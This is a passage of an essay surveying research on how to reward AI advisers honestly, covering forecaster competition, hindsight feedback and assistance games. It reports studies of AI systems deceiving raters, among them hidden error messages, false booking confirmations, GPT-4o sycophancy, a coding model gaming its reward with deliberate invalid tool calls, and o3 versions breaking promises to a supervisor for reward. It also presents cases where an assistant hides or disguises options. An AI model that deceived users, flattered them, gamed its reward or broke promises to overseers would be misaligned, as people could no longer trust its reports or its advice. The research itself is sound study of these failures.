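Hudson's solution gives the person forecasts for every option without requiring a random choice. The person asks two forecasters, and each earns its own score minus the other's. If the person takes an option whose result is easy to predict, both scores rise by the same amount, so neither forecaster gains by steering the person towards it.

In the example where treatment A succeeds half the time and B a quarter of the time, suppose one forecaster is honest and the other claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time. The patient judges each treatment by the more favourable forecast, so she still takes A. The honest forecaster earns -0.69 on average and the liar -0.92, a gap of about 0.22. If the liar instead claimed that B succeeds 90% of the time, the patient would take B, but the liar would end up about 1.19 behind.

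Hudson proves that if both forecasters know the true probabilities, they describe the best action honestly in every equilibrium and the decision-maker takes it. They have no strict incentive to be honest about the other actions, though a large error about one is risky because the rival could profit by making that option look better. If the decision-maker randomizes among the options she finds acceptable, she can get honest forecasts for all of them without risking the bad ones. Hudson also shows that any rule that treats all outcomes alike and gives such guarantees must be zero-sum, so a developer is unlikely to create these incentives by accident.

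Hudson tested this on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions, and deliberately let them learn how their forecasts affected the decision. Models trained for ordinary accuracy got better at forecasting the action that was taken but worse at forecasting the actions overall, and the decision-maker's utility levelled off early. With the zero-sum reward, accuracy and utility both kept rising, and models that had already learned to manipulate did so less. These results support the theory, but the decision-maker was a formula and the models didn't have to explain anything in words.

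The most doubtful assumption is that the forecasters have the same information. Suppose both know that treatment A succeeds 60% of the time. For treatment B, one knows the rate is 50% and the other believes it is 30%. Under the quadratic score, the better-informed forecaster earns nothing if it is honest, because the patient takes A and both have forecast A equally well. If it says 61% for B, she takes B. Its error is then 0.11 and its rival's is 0.20, so it gains 0.04 - 0.012 = 0.028 on average. This is much the same problem as in the decision market. Two copies of one model might have nearly the same information. Hudson found no such dishonesty in experiments where the two sets of forecasts differed slightly, but there is still no general proof.

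### Does she have to state her utility function?

Hudson argues that outcome shares require the person to specify her utility function, which is often hard. If she could do that well, a developer could train an assistant to maximize it instead. Under zero-sum competition, she only has to look at the forecasts and choose.

Caspar Oesterheld disagreed in a discussion with Hudson. An adviser can forecast the results of every option, and the person being advised can choose whichever she likes. Afterwards she only has to judge how good the actual outcome was, and she never has to write down a general formula. Oesterheld thought Hudson's method required more of her, because comparing whole probability distributions means weighing many outcomes that will never happen.

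Hudson replied that it is safer for people to see the forecasts and choose for themselves than to let a formula choose, since a formula is likely to leave something out. Oesterheld answered that people can choose this way under either method. He also worried that forecasters would search for options whose forecasts look good to the person choosing, and he thought people judge single outcomes better than large sets of possibilities.

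Oesterheld seems right that the person doesn't need a formula. But she still has to judge the outcome correctly, and a side effect that appears ten years later comes too late to affect most payments. *Joint Scoring Rules* also raises the problem that the outcome may change what she values or whether she can report it honestly.

### Paying for the effort to find out

So far the adviser has needed no effort to get his knowledge, which is why even a tiny share was enough. In practice, he may have to read studies or run tests first, and she can't see how hard he tried. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, ask how large a share to offer when she doesn't know what he could find out or how much effort it would take.

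Suppose the research would raise the expected value of her choice from 0 to 100. The adviser does the research only if his share of the 100 exceeds his cost. In the table, the ideal gain is what she would keep if she could observe his effort and repay only his cost.

| Cost of research | Ideal gain | Her gain with a 10% share | With a 50% share | With a 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
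| 30 | 70 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With a small share, she may get no research, and a large one gives away most of the benefit. With a 10% share, she can fall almost 90 short of the ideal if the research costs just over 10. With a 90% share, she falls 90 short when the research is free. A share of one half limits the shortfall to 50, and Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other payment scheme guarantees a limit this low, including schemes that also pay for forecasts.

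With *n* advisers, she gets the best guarantee by giving each of them 1/(*n* + 1) of the outcome, and she may then fall short by up to *n*/(*n* + 1) of the value of the information. Four advisers would get 20% each and leave her with 20%. This guarantee is poor and holds only if the advisers settle on an equilibrium that is good for her. She can do much better if she knows something about the costs of the information. For instance, a small share is enough if she knows that the information costs little compared with its value.

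Developers often penalize AI assistants for long reasoning or extra searches, which discourages research. A reward for good outcomes could be strong enough to make an assistant report what it already knows but too weak to make it look anything up.

A price schedule can also lead the adviser to gather the wrong information. Under Chen and Kash's rule, if he reports honestly, his expected pay is the square of the expected utility he reports. Suppose treatment A is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.9, and treatment B is worth 0.7 with probability one quarter and 0.1 otherwise. Without research, he recommends A and expects to earn 0.36. Testing A never changes his recommendation, because B is worth only 0.25 on average, but it raises his expected pay to 0.45. Testing B would sometimes reveal a better treatment and is worth 0.025 to her, but it raises his expected pay only to about 0.39, so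 he tests A, even though the result is useless to her. A fixed share would give him a reason to test B and none to test A. Oesterheld and Conitzer report that only fixed shares avoid this problem, so she has to choose between paying for an honest estimate of her prospects and paying for the most useful research.

In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the proper scoring rule that most increases a forecaster's pay for refining a belief when the forecast does not affect the outcome.

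### When the outcome is a loss

An adviser who gets a share of the outcome must lose when the decision-maker loses. In an ordinary prediction market, traders can bet that a project will fail, but letting advisers do this gives them a reason to recommend projects that fail. *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that such bets generally have to be banned for groups of advisers too. The decision-maker also can't pay advisers according to how much they change her mind. If two pieces of evidence imply the same expected utility, she must pay the same amount for each, even if one overturns her plans and the other confirms them. The paper suggests setting each adviser's share in advance, based on how much his information is likely to be worth to her.

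Sharing losses is often impractical with human advisers. An adviser who learns that every option is bad may want to withdraw before the loss arrives, unless his client can always decline them all and lose nothing. The law may also shield him from paying, or he may not have the money. But if he shares only her gains, he has a reason to recommend gambles. Suppose one investment is certain to gain 0.3 and another is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1. With 10% of the gains and none of the losses, he expects 0.03 from the safe investment and 0.05 from the gamble, even though the gamble returns zero on average.

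A fixed fee large enough to absorb an adviser's share of the worst loss would restore his incentives, but the client might not be able to afford it. A developer training an AI assistant doesn't need the fee, because the developer can give the assistant a negative reward without spending any money.

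## Rewarding an AI assistant by how the person's choice turned out

A developer who wants to reward an assistant in proportion to how well the person's choice turned out has to wait for the result. Most feedback arrives sooner. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of a conversation, or paid raters say which of two responses they prefer, and the developer trains the model to get better judgements. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

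### Why early ratings reward raised expectations

A shopper who rates an assistant before her purchase arrives can base her rating only on how good she expects the purchase to be. In the original product example, buying gives her a utility of +1 with probability 0.3 and -1 otherwise. Suppose she believes whatever the assistant tells her, and her rating equals the utility she expects if she rates before the purchase arrives, or the utility she got if she rates afterward.

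| What the assistant tells her | Average rating before the outcome | Average rating after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "It suits you", every time | 1 | -0.4 |

Lying earns the assistant a better rating if the person rates it before she sees how her choice turned out, and a worse one if she rates it afterwards. This difference depends on her trusting the assistant. A Bayesian rater who knew the assistant's policy would discount empty praise, but the policy changes with every round of training, so raters can hardly know it.

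In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem, in which raters see only part of what an AI system did. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If the user assumes that no error messages means success, training rewards the assistant for hiding them. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. They also describe *overjustification*, where the assistant accepts a worse outcome just to make its work look good.

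They prove that whenever training on such ratings produces a policy worse than the best one, it leads to deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Training picks the policy whose results look best to the rater. If its results are actually worse than the best policy's, the gap between how good they look and how good they are must be larger than under the best policy. That gap is the rater's average overestimate minus her average underestimate. So compared with the best policy, either she overestimates more, which is deceptive inflation, or she underestimates less, which is overjustification.

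In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed. The users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage harmful wishes, and it could identify the users who would reward this even when they were only 2% of the total. Extra safety training and filtering by another model helped in some settings but in others led to subtler manipulation.

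### Ratings from real users

OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the model's reward, and it said in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* that the changes had weakened its main reward signal. Some testers had found the model slightly off, but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI released it because user ratings were favourable. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

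Ratings of Anthropic's Claude give some idea of what a later rating could add. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search more than 500,000 rated interactions for advice that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. But approval was far below average when users had already acted against their values on Claude's advice, for example by sending a message it had drafted. Part of this drop comes from the method, because the classifier often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret. Users who had come to believe something false because of the conversation still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they had not found out, so a later rating helps only if the person has learned the truth by then.

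### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the rating after the evaluator has seen what came of the advice. Let *z* be the person's state of mind after the conversation, including what she believes and what she will do next. Let *U*(*s*, *z*) be the utility she can expect from then on if the true state is *s*. Her *foresight value* is

Σ *b*(*s* | *z*) × *U*(*s*, *z*),

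where *b*(*s* | *z*) is the probability she gives to state *s*. The *hindsight value* is

Σ *P*(*s*) × *U*(*s*, *z*),

where *P*(*s*) is the probability according to a model of the world that does not depend on the conversation.

The assistant influences *z*, which appears in both formulas because advice is useful only if it affects what she does. In the foresight value, *z* also determines the probabilities she uses to judge her prospects, so an assistant can raise that value just by making her more hopeful. It can raise her hindsight value only by changing what she does.

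Waiting for the real outcome is slow, and it can be dangerous because a half-trained model may give people bad advice. Liang and colleagues therefore use a language model to simulate what the person would do and what would follow, and the evaluator sees this before giving feedback. The developer keeps the conversation out of the prompt that generates the outcome. If the assistant falsely says that a television has 8K resolution and the person buys it, the simulated result depends on the television, not on the claim. The simulator may still be wrong about televisions, but the assistant's claims can't add to its errors.

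### Three kinds of advice

Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each conversation offered three options with a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution or whether a restaurant had a gluten-free menu. Only the assistant saw the table of features, some of which were marked as unspecified. The customer had one essential requirement and sometimes also wanted the lowest price. Sometimes the prices were hidden from her too.

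The person's utility was 0 if she chose nothing and -1 if her choice lacked the essential feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. If she needed an 8K television and paid $1,860 when the cheapest one cost $1,438, her utility was about 0.77.

The assistants were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and simulated the outcomes. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons, in which a simulated customer said which of two assistants had served her better. They trained the assistants on these comparisons with two methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a reward model on the comparisons, then uses it to reward the assistant's new responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on the recorded comparisons without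 a separate reward model.

With early feedback, customers' ratings rose throughout training while their utility fell. Llama-2-7B, trained with PPO on shopping, ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from -1 to 1 and an average utility of -0.71. At least 71% of customers must therefore have bought something that lacked the feature they needed, when buying nothing would have been better. When evaluators learned whether the purchase met the requirement, which the paper calls *partial hindsight*, the average rating was lower, at 0.41, but average utility was higher, at 0.18. Ratings and utility were closer still when evaluators saw full information about the options. Early feedback also lowered utility for restaurants and courses, and hindsight raised it.

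PPO did more damage than DPO when the feedback came early, probably because PPO lets the model try new responses and find which false claims the reward model scores highly.

Liang and colleagues also tested the shopping models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. Training on early feedback lowered the models' scores, while training with hindsight raised them. Hindsight training also gave better results than early feedback on tests of hallucination, sycophancy and privacy, so what the models learned while selling televisions seems to have carried over to other subjects.

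### The study with human shoppers

Two hundred people then each shopped with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. The researchers gave each participant a requirement and let them ask about the feature and the price. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. Buyers could also return the product.

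| | Trained on early feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of purchases regretted | 64% | 23% |

The participants were not spending their own money or shopping for their own requirements, so their regret was probably mild. Still, the two assistants in the first row got almost the same early rating, even though one of them left people worse off than if they had bought nothing.

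Hindsight did not make the assistants disclose everything. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A has them for $950, B has them for $770, and C's racks are unspecified. An assistant trained with partial hindsight told her that only A met her requirement. She bought A, and checking its racks would not have revealed that B was cheaper. Partial hindsight has a similar gap when an assistant talks someone out of a product that would have suited her, because she learns nothing more if she doesn't buy anything. An evaluator has to see the options the person did not choose in order to close these gaps.

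### Errors in the simulator

If the simulator never sees the conversation, the assistant can't deceive it but can still learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. In the two-state product example, suppose the simulator misses a share *m* of the faults in unsuitable products. Selling an unsuitable product then earns the assistant 2*m* - 1 on average, which is positive once *m* exceeds one half. A smaller *m* can also do harm if the assistant is unsure whether the product is suitable. When *m* is 0.2, the assistant gains reward on average from selling any product with more than a 37.5% chance of suiting the person, while she wants at least a 50% chance. Errors that are equally common in both directions are less serious because they shrink the reward without changing which advice earns more, as long as the simulator is right more than half the time.

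Liang and colleagues also used the assistant's own, smaller model as the simulator, and utility was still positive, at 0.12. They checked the simulated customers against people in ten shopping scenarios, with thirty people judging each. The simulated customers preferred the same store as the majority every time and took the same actions 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and the results of changing careers are much harder to simulate than a television's resolution.

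Real outcomes cannot replace simulation entirely, because they exist only for the advice a person received. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) deals with the same problem in a system that revises its drafts before showing one to the user. Users reply only to the draft they see, so a simulated user has to supply replies to the others.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

People ask assistants about matters that take years to play out. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

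Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a developer misses by judging advice before all its consequences have appeared. If each period counts γ times as much as the one before and hindsight covers *N* further periods, the omitted part is at most γ^(*N*+1) of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice. With γ at 0.99 per month, a year of hindsight may leave out up to 88% of that difference, and ten years up to 30%. The guarantee is useful for choosing a dishwasher, which either has the right racks or doesn't, but weak for choosing a pension.

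Early results can also be misleading. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI systems that sought a relationship with users and systems that avoided one. The relationship-seeking systems improved people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points more than the others, but this benefit faded over a month, and the systems did not improve people's long-term well-being. A rating the next morning would probably have favoured the relationship-seeking systems.

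Users' follow-up messages provide a quicker signal. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains models on these messages, such as a user's complaint that she had asked for a yes-or-no answer. This teaches a model to follow instructions, but a shopper who believes a false claim has no reason to complain about it.

Developers never learn about many outcomes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and only 37.1% of them completed a second survey about a year later. Missing answers can distort the assistant's incentives unless they are equally common after all advice and all outcomes. Suppose half of an assistant's users end up satisfied, and 50% of the satisfied users answer a follow-up but only 20% of the others do. Then 71% of the answers are favourable, and the assistant gains by giving advice whose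 failures go unreported. A developer could give more weight to the kinds of answer that users are less likely to give, much as decision markets do for rarely chosen actions. But the developer would have to estimate who doesn't answer, and no weighting can recover a kind of outcome that nobody reports.

### Credit for luck

Good advice sometimes turns out badly through bad luck. Luck that affects all advice alike slows down training but does not change which advice earns the most reward on average. If one treatment works 60% of the time and another 50%, the developer needs about 200 outcomes for each treatment before the expected difference is twice its standard error. If the rates are 60% and 59%, the developer needs about 19,000 for each.

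Training on comparisons between two assistants, as Liang and colleagues did, can also reward gambling. Suppose one assistant recommends an investment that always gains 0.6, and another recommends one that gains 1 with probability 0.51 and loses 1 otherwise. The gamble gains only 0.02 on average, but it beats the safe investment 51% of the time. If evaluators always prefer the assistant whose recommendation turned out better, training will favour the one that recommends the gamble. Only a reward proportional to realized utility avoids this, for the reasons given in the previous section. Outcomes in the simulated shops depended little on luck.

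### An assistant that aims at the measurement

An assistant can also affect which outcomes the developer counts. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on real users' reactions. According to a summary on daily.dev, this made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to persist and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. An assistant that gives advice could similarly tell a patient to ask her doctor whenever a recommendation might turn out badly.

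The assistant can influence the measurement even more easily if it reports the outcome itself. Lang and colleagues mention but do not analyze an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures her that they are growing. Her rating a year later would be no better informed than her first one. A rating can also mislead if the advice has changed her tastes, a problem covered in a later section.

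More generally, a model may learn to pursue the rating itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model whose goal is the shopper's satisfaction and one whose goal is a high score give the same advice whenever the score is accurate, so ordinary training cannot distinguish them.

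To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents to change what each copy believed about the grader. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could not finish without a restricted tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

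The models came from different stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that a late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a separate test of coding style, training another model to cheat for reward increased the grader's influence over its choices from 33 to 86 percentage points.

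These experiments involved no advice and no hindsight ratings, and the strength of the trend varied from test to test. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, because both copies of the earlier version broke fewer promises than before. Even so, the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would be rewarded, and better measurement of outcomes would not remove that dependence. A reward-seeking assistant might describe a television's resolution accurately because someone will check it, but still leave out a side effect that will appear long after the last rating.

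## Why an assistant that shares the person's goal may still hide things

Even an assistant whose only goal is the person's utility can have reasons to hide things from her. AI researchers study such cases with *assistance games*, in which a human and an assistant share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. The assistant has to infer what she wants from her actions.

Early analyses assumed that the assistant and the person could both see the whole situation. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where each sees only part of it.

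### What counts as interference

In their terms, an assistant's action *interferes with observations* if another available action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but gives the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another, in Blackwell's sense, if the person could produce the second by garbling the first. An assistant that writes no report because it is busy fixing a leak does not interfere, since writing the report would have changed what happened to the leak.

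Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy is less certain but still has correct probabilities, as in the commission example.

Sharing the user's goal removes some reasons to hide things. In one example, an assistant installs software on a remote machine that keeps no log, and the installation succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and -2 if it is not. Without a log, running it would lose her 0.5 on average, so she doesn't, and both get 0. If the assistant turns on logging first, she runs the experiment only after a success, and both get 0.5 on average. In Lang and colleagues' example, an assistant that learned from ratings hid its error messages instead.

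More generally, if the person can see everything the assistant sees, the assistant never needs to interfere with her observations. Suppose it does interfere under some optimal pair of strategies. It could take the more informative action instead, and she could garble the new observation herself and act exactly as before, so they would do just as well without the interference.

### Hiding in order to inform

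This argument fails if the assistant knows something the person doesn't and has no good way to share it. Suppose a user wants to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Of ten versions, only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. The computer shows her a list of the available versions, but only the assistant can see which versions are compatible. The assistant cannot write to her, but it can remove versions from the list before she sees it. The user and the assistant each get a reward of 1 if she installs a version that works and 0 otherwise.

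If the assistant leaves the list of versions alone, the person can only pick an available version at random, which works about 53% of the time if every combination with at least one working version is equally likely. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, whatever she picks will work. She does not have to understand any code, because she picks from the list as she would if it were untouched. Every optimal pair of strategies in this game requires the assistant to remove something.

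Each removal is interference when judged as a single action. If the assistant removes versions 3 and 7, anyone with the full list could cross out 3 and 7 herself, so the shorter list is a garbling of the full one. But the assistant's policy of removing exactly the incompatible versions is not interference, because nobody could reproduce it from the full list without knowing which ones to cross out. A person who knows the policy can tell which versions work from the shorter list, but not from the full one.

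Blackwell's result, which compares whole policies, still holds in this example. Neither list is more informative than the other, because the shorter one leaves out the incompatible versions that are available. Full disclosure would give her both facts and serve her at least as well as either list, but the example does not assume that the assistant can send everything it knows.

Emmons and colleagues prove that every assistance game has an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant does not interfere. At each step, they pick the optimal policy that leaves the person least uncertain about the world. Any more informative policy with the same effects would also be optimal, because she could garble what she saw, but it would leave her less uncertain. This contradicts how they picked the policy, so no such alternative exists.

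An assistant that can write freely to the person doesn't need to change the list. It can tell her that only versions 4 and 8 work with her other software. Emmons and colleagues caution that reading takes time and that people may misunderstand what an assistant writes. But a chatbot can nearly always write to the person, so this reason for hiding things seems more relevant to assistants that rank search results or fill a small screen.

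The channel also helps a person who doesn't know the assistant's policy. She would install a working version from the shortened list, but she might conclude that the missing versions were unavailable. If she would rather have replaced her other software to get the newest version, the assistant has hidden information she needed.

### Hiding in order to learn what she wants

An assistant may also change what a person sees so that her choice reveals her preferences. Suppose a user is choosing between two machines in a computing cluster. She cares a lot about whether a machine uses graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about whether the processor is from Intel or AMD. The assistant knows neither preference and will later have to choose a machine for her. Today both machines use ordinary processors, one from Intel and one from AMD, but the assistant can make one of them look like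 a graphics machine.

Getting her favourite processor today is worth 1, and getting the right kind of machine later is worth 10. Suppose each preference is equally likely to go either way. If she sees the real choice, she takes her favourite processor and gains 1, but the assistant learns nothing about her strong preference, which concerns graphics chips. It later guesses right half the time, for an average total of 6. If the assistant disguises one machine, her choice reveals that preference and she gains 10 later, but she gets her favourite processor only half the time, for an average total of 10.5.

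This is more troubling than the shortened list, because she sees something false and may get a machine she did not ask for. It counts as interference whether we judge the action or the policy.

Even if nothing were disguised, she could give the assistant the same information through a code, for example by taking the first machine if she prefers graphics chips and the second if she does not. That also yields 10.5, but she and the assistant would both have to know the code, and she would have to ignore her own preference between processors. Emmons and colleagues think people are unlikely to behave this way. Blackwell's result covers only how information improves the choice of the person who receives it. Here her choice also informs the assistant's later decision, and better information about today's machines makes her choice less revealing.

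Letting the assistant write to the person does not solve this problem if she cannot reply. If both can send messages, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant hides nothing and she picks what she likes. The assistant could ask her about a single decision, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make many decisions, where asking before each one would be a nuisance.

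### Signals, probes and conventions

A person can sometimes signal what she wants through her choices without losing anything. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot take turns placing blocks. One target shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2.

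If she wants the first shape and places her block at the side, a robot that assumes she is acting as if she were alone raises the probability of that shape only to one third. It then puts its own block on top and builds the wrong shape, and no other move of hers would have prevented this. If the robot instead expects her to signal, it becomes certain that she wants the first shape, because she would have placed her block on top if she wanted the second. She loses nothing by signalling here, since the second shape can start with either block. In the cluster example, she loses half a unit on average.

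An assistant can also learn by making proposals that it expects the user to reject. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models users who find large changes, such as a sweeping rewrite of their code, hard to evaluate. In one example, a change of size *d* is worth *d* to the user, but its size deters her as much as a loss of *d*²/2 would. She accepts a change of size 2 half the time. The assistant learns most about how strongly size deters her by proposing a change of about size 3, which she accepts less than one time in five.

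In a simulated task with two proposals and two possible goals, the researchers' planner first proposed a less valuable step that would reveal which goal the user wanted. It reached the right goal in 81.5% of runs, compared with 55.5% for a planner that looked equally far ahead but did not consider what it would learn from the user's answer. The first planner did not disguise anything, but it also did not start by proposing the option that looked best.

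*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a person and an assistant could learn a convention from scratch. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only her action and responds. The paper's methods achieve at least about 63% of the average reward from the best fixed pair of strategies, minus a shortfall that shrinks over time. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about hard computational problems is false.

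Agreeing on a code beforehand makes learning much faster. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth of its size takes roughly 100 times as many rounds with a code and 10,000 times as many without one.

These guarantees hold only if her preferences do not react to what she and the assistant do. In a game with three possible preferences and two signals, if her preferences react in the worst way, the assistant can end up guessing right at most half the time, even though some fixed convention would have been right at least two thirds of the time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also leave open the case in which the assistant has private information, as advisers usually do.

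### Hiding to prevent mistakes

So far we have assumed that the person makes the best choice given what she knows. If she makes mistakes, an assistant may also have a reason to shorten its message, even when neither of them has private information.

Suppose a user has to run a command with one of two options. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual shows her which option is better and by how much. A short summary shows her only which is better, so she expects that option to be worth 4.

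Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of error-prone choice, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of β times its expected utility. A higher β means fewer mistakes. At β = 1, her average utility with the summary is

4 × *e*⁴/(*e*⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93,

and with the manual it is

½ × 7 × *e*⁷/(*e*⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × *e*/(*e* + 1) ≈ 3.86.

With the summary, she picks the wrong option 1.8% of the time. With the manual, she almost never picks it when the better option is worth 7, but picks it 27% of the time when the better option is worth 1. The manual makes her careless when little is at stake, and those extra mistakes lose more value than she gains by making fewer mistakes when a lot is at stake.

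Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that the manual is longer and easier to misread, but their calculation does not include length, so one sentence giving the exact values would do the same harm. The benefit of hiding the values is less than 2% of the person's utility, and it becomes a loss if she makes many more mistakes.

| β | Average utility with the summary | Average utility with the manual |
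|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.98 |

The two are equal at a β of about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any single decision, a sufficiently error-prone person does at least as well with the extra detail. A person who rarely errs does better without the detail if it only changes how much better the best option is, but she should have it if it can change which option is best. This reason for hiding therefore covers a narrow class of facts.

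Letting the assistant and the person exchange messages does not remove the assistant's reason to hide things, because neither has anything to tell the other. That reason disappears only if the person chooses without error. Blackwell's argument assumes that she can ignore any detail that does not help her, but that assumption does not hold in this model.

The best course of action can also be the wrong one to suggest if the person is likely to make mistakes along the way. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) describes an inexperienced user who can go left and collect 0.5, or go right and face a second choice that brings either 1 or -1. Without help, she goes left. She would pick at random at the second choice, so going right would be worth 0 on average.

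The assistant knows that going right twice brings 1. If it suggests this and she follows each suggestion with probability α, she gets

(1 - α)/2 + α²

on average. This is below 0.5 whenever α is between 0 and one half, and falls to about 0.44 when she follows one suggestion in four. An assistant that shares her goal would then suggest going left and not mention the better route. In Dieckow and Murena's simulations, the assistant did most harm when it greatly overestimated how often the user would follow it. When each suggestion made her less likely to accept the next, and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for critical moments.

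Proposals that are hard to judge can have the same effect. In another of Zhu and colleagues' simulations, a planner that offered closer, easier steps got users to their preferred goal in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for one that considered only the next proposal. The advantage disappeared when users could easily evaluate large changes.

A person's limited attention or weak self-control can also give an assistant that shares her goal a reason to hide things. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows that accurate but partial advice can stop a person from checking further and leave her worse off, even after counting the effort she saves. Someone with weak self-control who is trying to save money may be better off not hearing about a sale.

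### How much to hide from a shopper

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shop where the assistant has private information and the shopper makes mistakes. The shop sells five products, each worth the sum of two ratings drawn at random between 0 and 1. The shopper sees every first rating, and the assistant sees some of the second ratings. The assistant cannot tell the shopper what it sees, but it can hide products. The shopper then chooses among the rest by their first rating, with random errors. However many products it hides, the assistant does best to hide those with the lowest second ratings, counting any rating it cannot see as 0.5.

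In one set of simulations, the assistant saw two of the second ratings. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her. As her choices became more reliable, hiding that many did more harm, because it removed products she had good reason to prefer. In another set, the number of ratings the assistant saw varied. When it saw none, each additional hidden product lowered the average result. The more ratings it saw, the more products it did best to hide.

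The extreme cases have exact averages. A careful person here always takes the visible product with the highest first rating.

| Products hidden | Careful person, assistant sees no ratings | Careful person, assistant sees all five | Random choice, assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

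If the assistant could tell the careful person its five ratings, she would add them to her own and get 1.48 on average. Even the best amount of hiding gives her only a little over half of what she would gain from being told.

A shopper who sees two out of five products can't tell whether the assistant removed the other three because they were poor or because nobody paid it to show them. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could tell users when they have interfered with what users see, and let users override the interference.

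## How financial advisers are paid and what clients get

Financial advice offers plenty of evidence on these questions, because contracts set out advisers' pay and account statements show what clients got. None of the usual ways of paying advisers gives them a full share in the client's outcome, and each gives them a reason not to give some good advice.

### What each form of pay rewards

| Form of pay | What it rewards | Advice it discourages |
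|---|---|---|
| Commission | Sales, especially of products with high commissions | Keep what you have, buy a cheap index fund, pay off your debts |
| Percentage of assets | Bringing money into the account and keeping it there | Pay off your mortgage, buy a house, spend more |
| Hourly fee | Time spent | A quick answer |
| Flat fee | Many clients and little work on each | Anything that takes long research |
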